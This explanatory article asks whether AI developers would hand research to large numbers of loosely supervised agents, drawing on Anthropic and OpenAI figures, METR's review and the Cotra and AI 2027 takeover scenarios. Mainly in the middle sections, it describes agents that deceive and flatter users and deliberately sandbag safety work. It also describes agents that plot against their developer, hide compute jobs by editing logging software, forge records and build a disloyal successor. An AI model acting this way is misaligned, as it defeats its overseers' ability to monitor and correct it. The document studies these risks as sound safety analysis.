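# Would AI developers give AI agents research autonomy at the scale takeover scenarios assume?

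## How AI research is done and what it means to delegate it

AI research automation means using AI systems to develop AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), already hand part of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Many accounts of how AI systems might take control from people start with a company whose agents do most of its research while few people watch. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes putting AI systems fully in charge of developing more advanced ones as a core element of some of the riskiest scenarios.

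A story of this kind has a business decision inside it. The agents use the company's machines, code and money because somebody at the company let them. Whether they would then abuse the position is a question about the behaviour of AI systems. Whether they get the position at all depends on managers, who have reasons to grant it and reasons to refuse. If developers would refuse, the story loses its opening. (Stories in which agents steal computing power, or escape from a company's control, need no such permission.)

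The idea behind these stories is much older than AI agents. Toner and colleagues trace it to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The current term is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems, which then speed it up further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for the end point of that process, a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Companies and their critics use the term in both senses, which differ widely because AI can speed up AI research for years with people still involved. Toner and colleagues warn that as more of the research is automated, people understand and control less of it and have less time to react to its results.

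### From an idea to the core model

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty AI research tasks in six phases, and AI developers themselves have begun to use the list. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, modelled it on O\*NET, the database economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's own agents by the same scheme and gives the phases as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

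A hypothetical but typical improvement shows how they connect. Suppose a researcher suspects that the company's training text contains too many near-copies of the same web pages, and that filtering them out would produce a better model for the same money.

The company has more ideas than machines to test them on, so a team lead must first *decide* which to test, and picks the filter over a dozen rival proposals and gives it a share of the cluster. The researcher then *designs* the test, choosing how similar two pages must be to count as copies, how big the trial models should be and what scores would count as success. An engineer *builds* the filter and uses it to make a cleaned copy of the dataset. In the *run* phase, the team trains one small model on the old data and one on the cleaned data, and somebody watches both runs for trouble. (Epoch AI also includes in this phase the upkeep of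 the hardware and of the service that answers customers' requests.) The researcher then *analyses* the scores. The model trained on the cleaned data may have scored higher by luck, or because the filter changed the balance between languages. Last, the researcher *communicates* the result in a memo to the leads, who must decide whether to repeat the test at a larger size and, eventually, whether to use the filter in the core training run, the very expensive run that produces the company's next main model.

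OpenAI points out that a failure at any one step can hold up the whole research loop. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described their work in much the same way, as a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. They came up with hypotheses quickly and spent most of their time on implementation, but the work depended on both.

Toner and colleagues divide the work by job instead. Research scientists form hypotheses, rank ideas, allocate computing power and interpret odd results, while research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing and fix bugs. The scientists' work relies on research judgment, or research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile problems, recognise trustworthy results and abandon dead ends. In the example, this judgment matters when the lead picks the filter, when the researcher doubts the scores and when the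 company considers the core run. A developer could delegate all the coding in the project and still leave those three judgments to people.

The trial models also take up experiment compute, the computing capacity that a company uses to test research ideas. The company has to divide its chips among these tests, core training runs, services for customers and the agents themselves.

Epoch AI calls its list a first attempt and acknowledges that it is limited because it describes how people do the research. Agents might not need to write memos if they can pass results to one another in other ways, and future systems might make progress without following anything like the six phases.

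### Inside an agent's session

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

A session starts with a request in ordinary language, such as "write the duplicate filter and try it on a sample of pages." The model writes a short piece of text that calls a tool, for example to open a file or run a command. Software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model then writes its next call. This continues until the agent finishes, asks the user a question or is interrupted.

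People can watch such a session more or less closely. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve every action. Users can switch to automatic approval, and Anthropic found that experienced users do this more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The agent also stops on its own, for example to offer a choice between approaches or to ask for a missing password.

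An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, by using a tool that launches a copy of a model with written instructions. Each subagent does its work and reports back. In the example, an engineer might ask one agent to find the best setting for the filter, and that agent might start ten subagents to try ten settings at once. The engineer has made one request and may read only one report. A subagent with the right tools can start more subagents. OpenAI counts both agents and subagents when it measures how many agents its researchers run at the same time.

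### The automation levels

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does. Anthropic has adopted the scale for its own reports and, as Mint describes, writes the levels as AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Epoch AI's label | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with a lookup or some polishing; the work itself stays the same |
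| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

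The upper levels are easier to tell apart on a single task. Suppose the run on the cleaned data crashes overnight because the filter left some empty pages in the dataset and the training code divides by each page's length.

At AL2 an engineer reads the logs, pastes the error message into a chat window and gets back a list of likely causes. The engineer then searches the data, finds the empty pages and fixes the filter by hand. At AL3 the engineer gives an agent one job at a time, such as searching the logs for the first bad value, writing a script that scans for abnormal pages, or drafting a fix. The agent does most of the typing, but the engineer chooses each job and works out what went wrong from the results. At AL4 the engineer writes one sentence telling the agent that the run crashed and asking it to find out why. The agent tests several explanations, isolates the empty pages, fixes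 the filter and confirms the fix on a short trial. The engineer reads the agent's report, perhaps asks whether the fault has spoiled other runs, and approves the restart.

At AL5, an agent detects the crash, finds the cause, changes the filter and restarts the run without being asked. The engineer learns of it from a log in the morning, or never does. If the repair also removed half of the mathematics pages, the comparison between the two datasets is now invalid, and no one has had reason to notice. Mint reports that Anthropic describes this level as a system that identifies the problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution, all without people. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic places part of its research at AL4 and none of the work it has measured at AL5.

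An incident at Anthropic looks much like the AL4 case. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave the problem to Claude, the company's model, with some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked out its own method, testing one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging option, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. They also depend on how broadly a task is defined. In the same company, "find the cause of this crash" might be rated AL4 and "keep this month's experiments on course" AL2, so many small tasks can have high ratings while humans still closely direct the research as a whole.

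### Difficulty, speed and secrecy

Claude spent about two hours on the crashing jobs, and Anthropic estimated that a person would have needed two to three days. Time horizons are based on the human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs or how long anyone would leave it alone. METR, which publishes the best-known time horizons, tests models with no people to consult and no real consequences, as Anthropic notes. Epoch AI adds that the tests leave out much of what makes research hard, such as running five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

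Uplift is how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as a benefit equal to having all of a company's employees run five times faster. It warns that this would not necessarily make research five times faster, because labour is only one of the inputs to research. If a trial model takes a week to train, an engineer who writes a filter in an hour instead of a day still has to wait a week for the result.

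Most of the relevant activity takes place through internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. Toner and colleagues found that researchers at frontier developers commonly work with new models before their public release. They think AI research could accelerate greatly inside a company with few signs visible outside. A developer could likewise delegate research on a large scale for some time before outsiders noticed.

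### Number, authority and supervision

The word "autonomy" covers how many agents a company runs, what they may decide and who checks them, but a company can change any one of these without changing the others.

The number of agents is some indication of how much work they do, but a poor indication of how much power they have. Developers already use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers, as Toner and colleagues describe, but a model that grades answers decides only the grade. Ten thousand agents doing such work would pose a different problem from a single agent with the authority to launch a core training run.

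Developers can give AI agents different degrees of authority over research. An agent may choose only its method, or also how much computing power to use, which problem to work on, or whether a change goes into the core model. In one Anthropic experiment, agents proposed and tested their own hypotheses about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule. OpenAI likewise reports that its staff still set research goals, choose which findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, stop or release a system. An agent's instructions may also differ from what its access allows it to do. For example, an agent told only to find a bug could still start a training run if it had full access to a cluster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that companies track the permissions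 of their AI systems separately from the use of AI in high-stakes decisions.

Supervision can mean that a person approves each action beforehand, that a person reads the results afterwards, or that an automated monitor, itself an AI system, screens what the agents do. Chan and colleagues require an overseer to understand the research process and exercise informed control over it. A reviewer who approves code without understanding it does not meet that standard, even if the company records the code as reviewed. They use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets. A company with enough reviewers and good tools can still have such a gap, because checking takes time and money and the company may choose to skip it.

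The AL scale leaves out the number of agents and combines the other two dimensions. Moving from AL4 to AL5 widens what the agent decides and removes the person who approves the result, but a company could make either change without the other. It could let agents choose their own problems while people review every finding, or it could limit agents to fixed tasks with no human review.

Takeover scenarios that begin with authorised research depend on the delegation premise, which is that a developer lets thousands of loosely supervised agents carry out its AI research. The premise requires a large number of agents, wide authority and little supervision in the same company at the same time. Evidence for one of these parts is weak evidence for the whole, though the parts affect one another. Chan and colleagues observe that automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions per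 hour than people do, all of which may need review. With a fixed staff, each added agent leaves less human attention for the others, and the company must then hire reviewers, hand the checking to other AI systems or accept some work without review.

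## What takeover scenarios assume about delegation

Two accounts of AI takeover describe in some detail how a company would delegate research to AI. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains one very capable model, Alex, and sets a huge number of copies to work on research. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it develops models from Agent-1 to Agent-5.

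Cotra assumes the delegation and asks what would follow from it. Under her "racing forward" assumption, AI companies train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before building ones that could overpower humanity. Under her "naive safety effort" assumption, they work hard on everyday good behaviour but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. She adopts both without claiming that either is true, because in her experience discussions of takeover tend to turn into discussions of how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to set that question aside. Her essay is therefore weak evidence that a real developer would behave like Magma. She does suspect that both assumptions could come true, because she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race ahead and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first.

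*AI 2027* is a forecast, so OpenBrain's choices in it are predictions about how a developer would behave. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors say they aimed for predictive accuracy and call the scenario their best guess, but also one of many possible futures. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for these events, though their median dates were somewhat later.

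### One decision or many small ones

In Cotra's scenario, Magma gives its permission once, after Alex has trained in a laboratory setting without a live internet connection and passed every safety test the staff can devise. The company then connects copies of Alex to the outside world and puts them to work. Cotra expects ordinary training to remove visible faults, such as offensive language or the accidental deletion of a codebase. A company that cared a great deal about safety in general, but did not worry about takeover in particular, could therefore look at the test results and consider the deployment responsible.

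She admits that the sharp separation between laboratory and deployment is a simplification. She thinks a slower course is more likely, in which models improve over years of use and there is no clear line between using one model and training the next.

OpenBrain delegates work to its agents gradually. In January 2027 each researcher manages a team of Agent-2 copies, which are almost as good as the best human engineers but have the research taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist. By March Agent-3 can do all the coding, and the company keeps its engineers mainly to manage the agents. By June the agents write code, test it and add it to the shared codebase themselves. Agent-3 also begins to advise on how to allocate resources. The staff are sceptical at first but defer to it more as its short-term advice turns out well. By September Agent-4 has significant control over the company's daily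 operations. It also guards the network, because it is the best hacker available and OpenBrain fears Chinese theft.

Each of these steps has an ordinary business reason, and nobody in the story has yet approved the arrangement as a whole. The first formal vote comes in October, after researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. A committee of company and government members votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. By then the agents already have the authority, and taking it back is harder to agree to than withholding it would have been. Cotra makes a similar point about Magma, which could shut Alex down but would expect a competitor to deploy something like it anyway.

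OpenBrain hands its research to 300,000 agents by accepting a series of small proposals, each made when the previous one seemed to be working. A real company might well refuse if somebody proposed the whole handover at once, but to avoid this outcome OpenBrain would have had to turn down one of the smaller proposals.

The scenario has a second ending, in which people stay in control. It branches off at the October vote, after OpenBrain has already delegated most of its research. According to the notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the company then uses Agent-4 to help train a safer replacement, because research has become too fast for people to keep up unaided. This ending keeps much of the delegation but changes how the company responds to the warning signs.

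OpenBrain wants to stay ahead of its American competitors and China, and the more of its research it automates, the faster it moves. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that companies in this position would probably release few new models because they would rather spend the resources on speeding up their research further. In that case, the benefit of delegation would not depend on sales to customers, and a poor public product would not be evidence that a company had limited delegation internally.

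### Where the numbers come from

Neither company starts by deciding how many agents it wants. The numbers follow from the hardware.

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained Alex already has the chips to run many copies. Cotra estimates hundreds of thousands or millions. To support her claim about speed, she compares chips with brains. Using Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that matching a brain takes about 10^15 operations per second, she calculates that about ten of the leading chips of 2021 would be enough. Storing as much information as the brain's synapses hold would take about 1,000 of those chips, assuming one byte per synapse. A model of that size would therefore run on chips with about 100 times the computing power it needed to think at human speed. The comparison is crude, but it gives a reason to expect copies that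 work much faster than people.

The figures for Agent-3 have a similar basis. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that running it takes about as much computing power as running a present-day model with ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If OpenBrain devotes 6% of its computing capacity to Agent-3, it can run about 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed. The main text equates these to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times as fast as normal, or four copies per coder. But the note on the calculation uses roughly eight copies per coder. So the size of this workforce is uncertain by about a factor of two, even if one accepts everything else.

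In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. The scenario's supplementary *Compute Forecast* translates that speed into 500 words per second and projects about a million copies by the end of 2027, still using 6% of the company's computing capacity. When agents use so small a share, a company has little reason to limit how many it runs.

OpenBrain's managers do not fully control the number of agents, because Agent-3 decides how much computation each task should get and can start more copies of itself to clear a bottleneck.

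The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 speed up algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods rather than more hardware) only fourfold, because coding is just one part of the work. The number of copies matters for takeover mainly because it affects supervision.

### What the agents may do and what people still check

The table compares the two accounts on the three dimensions of the delegation premise. Alex and the later OpenBrain models have far more authority than a coding assistant, though every row includes some human checking.

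| System | Number and speed | Authority | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's Alex, after deployment | Hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, many times human speed | Research on chips, robots and AI training software; internet access; where useful, money to invest or hire with and remote control of machinery | People send instructions and judge broad results such as profits, but cannot assess detailed decisions |
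| Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, spring 2027 | 200,000 copies, 30 times human speed | All coding, in teams that engineers manage | Older models screen the output; people read a small part of it |
| Agent-3, June 2027 | 250,000 copies, faster than people | Writes, tests and adds code by itself; runs experiments; advises on strategy | Researchers give high-level feedback and spend most of their time trying to keep up |
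| Agent-4, September 2027 | 300,000 copies, about 50 times human speed | Much of daily operations; cybersecurity; research towards its own successor | People can barely follow; Agent-3 checks every line of code and reports suspicious activity |
| Agent-5, mid-2028 | 400,000 copies at its launch in late 2027, later about 200 times human speed | All of the company's computing capacity; needs permission only for high-level decisions | Monitoring exists in name only; people almost always accept its recommendations |

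Secrecy makes OpenBrain's supervision problem worse. In early 2027, only 200 people at OpenBrain know what its best model can do, and ten of them work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. If the group stayed the same size until September, the copies of Agent-4 would do about 75,000 hours of thinking, measured at human speed, for every hour one of these people worked. Nobody would need to read all of it, but to check more of it, OpenBrain would have to tell more people what its models can do, and it fears spies.

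OpenBrain tries to supervise its agents by testing them for honesty, setting traps that give them a chance to misbehave, and training detectors to look for signs of deception in their internal activity. But it increasingly relies on weaker AI systems to check stronger ones. People need several days to verify what Agent-3 does in one day, so the company uses Agent-2 to reduce the load. When Agent-5 later proves cheaper and more capable than Agent-3 and Agent-4, managers find it hard to justify paying more for a worse model, and Agent-2 ends up doing most of the monitoring. People can still read all of Agent-5's code but do not understand it. Chan and colleagues would not count this as oversight, because they require an overseer to understand the research.

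"Loosely supervised" in this scenario therefore describes a company that spends money on supervision and largely trusts it. Cotra's Magma is in much the same position. Its researchers keep rewarding good results after deployment, but the results have become too coarse to show how the agents got them. Evidence that real developers monitor their agents would refute the delegation premise only if it also showed that the monitoring works at the speed and volume the scenarios describe.

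### How much delegation a takeover needs

Agent-4 and Alex represent a strong version of the premise, in which agents set the direction of research and people cannot follow it or tell whether it serves the company. People still keep some formal authority. Magma tells its agents to design better chips, and OpenBrain's leaders hold votes.

A company could delegate much less than this. In a weak version of the premise, people decide what to investigate and understand the main results, while agents write and review most of the code and have wide access to the company's systems. OpenBrain roughly matches this version with Agent-3 in June 2027. Its best researchers still contribute research taste and planning, and its research would slow by half without its people.

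The weak version already makes some steps of a takeover possible. In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes a company that has handed work to AI systems and still tries to oversee them. The systems write so much, so quickly, that they can evade the safeguards and use some of the company's computing power without being monitored. He calls this a "rogue deployment".

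For example, suppose that agents maintain the software that assigns jobs to a cluster and records what each job does. One agent changes the software so that it leaves certain jobs out of the record. A second agent reviews and passes the change, and an engineer approves it from a summary. Agents could then run work that appears in no log. The agents would need access to this software, and no person could have read the change closely, but they wouldn't need permission to choose a research topic. Having many agents would help because the change would be harder to notice among thousands of others, though a few copies of the agent might be enough to make it.

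The same access could let the agents control what people see. Cotra suggests that Alex could answer a request for records with impressive forgeries, and thinks this is more realistic because Alex would have written almost all of the data centre's code. Agents that run experiments could also falsify results, and the people directing the research would then base their decisions on bad evidence.

Agents would find it harder to build a disloyal successor under the weak version, because they would have to hide their work inside a project that people had chosen and broadly understood. Somebody who knew the project's purpose might notice results that did not fit. The strong version removes much of this difficulty. Agent-4's assigned task includes research on how to make Agent-5 follow OpenBrain's rules. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that research on making Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead would look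 very similar, so Agent-4 could do most of it openly. Agent-4 also deliberately does poor work on the few safety projects that might expose it, which is easier when it is the best judge of which projects are promising.

Neither version gives the agents control over the world outside the company. In *AI 2027*, government and military officials later give Agent-5 a role in weapons development, factory construction and public administration. Magma gives Alex internet access and other outside powers. If a laboratory delegated all its research but kept its agents away from money, machinery and officials, it would meet the scenarios' assumption about delegation but not all the conditions for these takeovers. The agents might still get around those limits by hacking, depending on their abilities and the company's security.

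All of the hostile steps also require misaligned goals, ones that conflict with what the developer intended. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 runs as 250,000 copies with wide access. It flatters its users and sometimes misleads them, but it does not plot against the company. Agent-4, which does plot against the company, runs as 300,000 copies, only slightly more. It is also more capable and has more authority, but its plotting depends on its goals. With Agent-3's goals, Agent-4 would still have the opportunity to build a disloyal successor but no reason to do so.

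Delegation would have some consequences even if the agents' goals were harmless. Agents could do damage by mistake. The staff would also lose track of the research, the company would come to depend on its agents, and more capable models would arrive sooner. These changes would leave people less able to notice misaligned goals in a later model, and less willing to stop using it if they did.

Kokotajlo and Lifland think a misaligned AI would more likely stay inside the company than escape, because the company might eventually notice an escape, whereas an agent that keeps its developer's trust gets more responsibility and a chance to design its successor. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, for instance because agents outside the data centre could act without waiting for human approval. Their argument depends on the developer giving agents a lot of responsibility. A company that delegated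 little would close off the route that OpenBrain's agents take, but it would also give a misaligned agent less reason to stay.

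## How much research AI developers already hand to agents

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in the autumn of 2026 on how much of their own research they give to agents. The companies measured different things and mostly did the measuring themselves. METR also spent eleven weeks that autumn reviewing Anthropic's internal data, which provides some outside check on that company.

### Anthropic's automation index

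Anthropic rates its research on the AL scale and calls the result the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built a prototype of the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude did most of the rating. If the records for one bug consist of an engineer's short request, Claude's report of the fix and the engineer's approval, the work looks like AL4. If the engineer chose every step and sent Claude six separate instructions, it looks more like AL3.

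By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (AL4) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so about two-thirds must have been at AL3, under close human direction.

The exact percentage may be unreliable for several reasons. Claude was judging work that Claude had done, and it may have taken an agent's confident report as proof that the agent had done the job. Written records could also exaggerate the agent's share, because they include the engineer's request and the agent's answer but may omit the time the engineer spent working out what to ask for. And with so much work at AL3, a slightly more generous rater could move a lot of it up to AL4. But the same problems would have affected the February figure, so they probably don't explain most of the rise.

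Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. The total across all its platforms may have been higher. The count gives equal weight to an agent that tidies a file and one that runs a week of experiments.

### How heavily OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI reports its researchers' use of agents in dollars, at the list prices outside customers pay. Its first figures were for mid-August, and it updated them in November. The September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

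| Agent use per day, at list prices | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The median roughly quadrupled in two months. These sums are not what the agents cost OpenAI, and they would also rise if researchers gave the same work to a more expensive model. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and the people who maintain its infrastructure.

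OpenAI also measures running time in "agent-workdays" of eight hours. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The Argentine news site Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) that the figure for October was 5.7 per researcher, up from about half an agent-workday in May. The October figure is not directly comparable with the August one because it is per calendar day, including weekends. If researchers work five days a week, it is equivalent to about eight agent-workdays per working day.

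By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers had run at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth had run at least sixteen, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. These are peak numbers. The average of 5.7 agent-workdays is about 46 hours of running time a day, or roughly two agents per researcher around the clock.

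At that rate OpenAI would need nearly 16,000 people in its research organisation to keep 30,000 agents busy. Either Anthropic runs far more agents per person or the two companies count differently. Anthropic might, for example, include agents that are open but waiting, or engineers outside its research teams might run many of the 30,000. So the agent counts are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

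In January, OpenAI's researchers mainly used agents to write code for research and infrastructure. By August every kind of use had grown, with noticeable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. Researchers now ask each other for less help. Fewer of them post in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because attendance fell. Agents have taken over a service that colleagues used to provide, which is better evidence of delegation than a rise in spending.

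High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, but the fraction could be that small even if agents did all the planning. A decision about which project to fund might take one paragraph, while the code for that project might take ten thousand lines.

### Who has the ideas

OpenAI came closer to addressing authority when it asked its researchers where the central ideas in two recent models had come from. The models were GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, the same day as OpenAI's second report. Infobae gives the answers by team.

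For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central, though models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, the researchers in post-training (the later stages, which shape how the model behaves) and in safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

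These are recollections, and they could be wrong in either direction. A researcher who has worked with an agent for a week may not remember who first made a suggestion, and people tend to give themselves too much credit. The contrast between the two models is still interesting because the same company asked its staff the same question about both. The models were released about eleven weeks apart, and staff described agents going from carrying out ideas to sometimes improving them. In both cases the researcher had already picked the problem.

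Staff opinions varied. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to check closely before testing it at a larger scale. One researcher thought people still had better ideas but had no confidence that this would last. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer who had a model from 2024. The poll was tiny, but it suggests that for many jobs a researcher would now turn to an agent before a colleague.

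According to OpenAI, by September it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system has some freedom to choose its methods but almost none to set the research agenda.

### Running time, code and output

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long the agents ran, but Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of "research output" for each day that the human researchers worked. More running time doesn't always mean more research. An agent that tries ten wrong fixes before finding the right one runs longer than an agent that finds it at once, but both produce the same fix. A researcher might also start five agents on one problem and throw away four of the answers.

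The share of code that Claude writes also depends on which code is counted. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code that never reach the shared codebase. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tools fail to attribute some of Claude's lines to Claude, and because other software generates some of the remaining code.

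Companies' figures for the share of code written by AI are hard to compare. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, at a time when Anthropic put Claude's share in the low single digits. Google was probably not that far ahead. Its figure may have included short completions that engineers accepted while typing, which involve much less delegation than handing a task to an agent.

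The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts code without accounting for its quality. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. It reasoned that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

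Some of the extra code does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No company would have paid an engineer to spend four years on those errors, so the fixes were presumably worth less to Anthropic than four years of labour.

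OpenAI tracks the number of experiments run by each person who runs any, a measure somewhat closer to research itself. In August 2026 this number reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI points out that its supply of computing power also grew a lot over that period, so agents may explain only part of the increase. The number also doesn't show whether the experiments got better.

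### What staff think agents do for them

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about how much AI increased their output. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which avoids the problem with the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible.

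People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

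That trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show that the much stronger agents of late 2026 slow people down. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that developers were probably faster with AI by then. It couldn't measure the gain reliably, partly because some developers kept out of the trial tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. These may well have been the tasks on which AI helped most. The first trial is still evidence that developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed. Its participants had used AI on their own work for months and were still wrong about whether it made them faster or slower.

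Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason to expect some overestimation. METR (2026) was more critical of a different staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the survey's wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold figure by considering what would follow if it were true. Anthropic had estimated that AI would double the company's overall pace of progress only if the uplift were about ten times larger than it had observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood thinks a gain of about fivefold would be enough, provided everyone at the company really works five times faster. If so, a real fourfold gain in March would already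 have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace. Either the staff had overestimated their gains or AI progress was about to become much faster than most people expected.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 gives a partial answer. Between mid-August and late October, its researchers looked at Anthropic's data on training and computing power, examined test results for unreleased models and interviewed staff. METR takes no payment for this work, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it free access to their models.

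METR mainly measured how quickly the models were improving. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's broader estimate was also that the pace had about doubled, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

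In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them, and because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

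If AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. On Redwood's rough conversion, staff would have worked somewhat less than five times faster, well short of twelve, so Redwood seems to have been right to distrust the polls. But the acceleration was larger than some sceptics had predicted. Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

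The doubling may be an overestimate. Benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that progress on them could exaggerate the real improvement. It also thought progress in the comparison period might have been unusually slow. Readers cannot resolve this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

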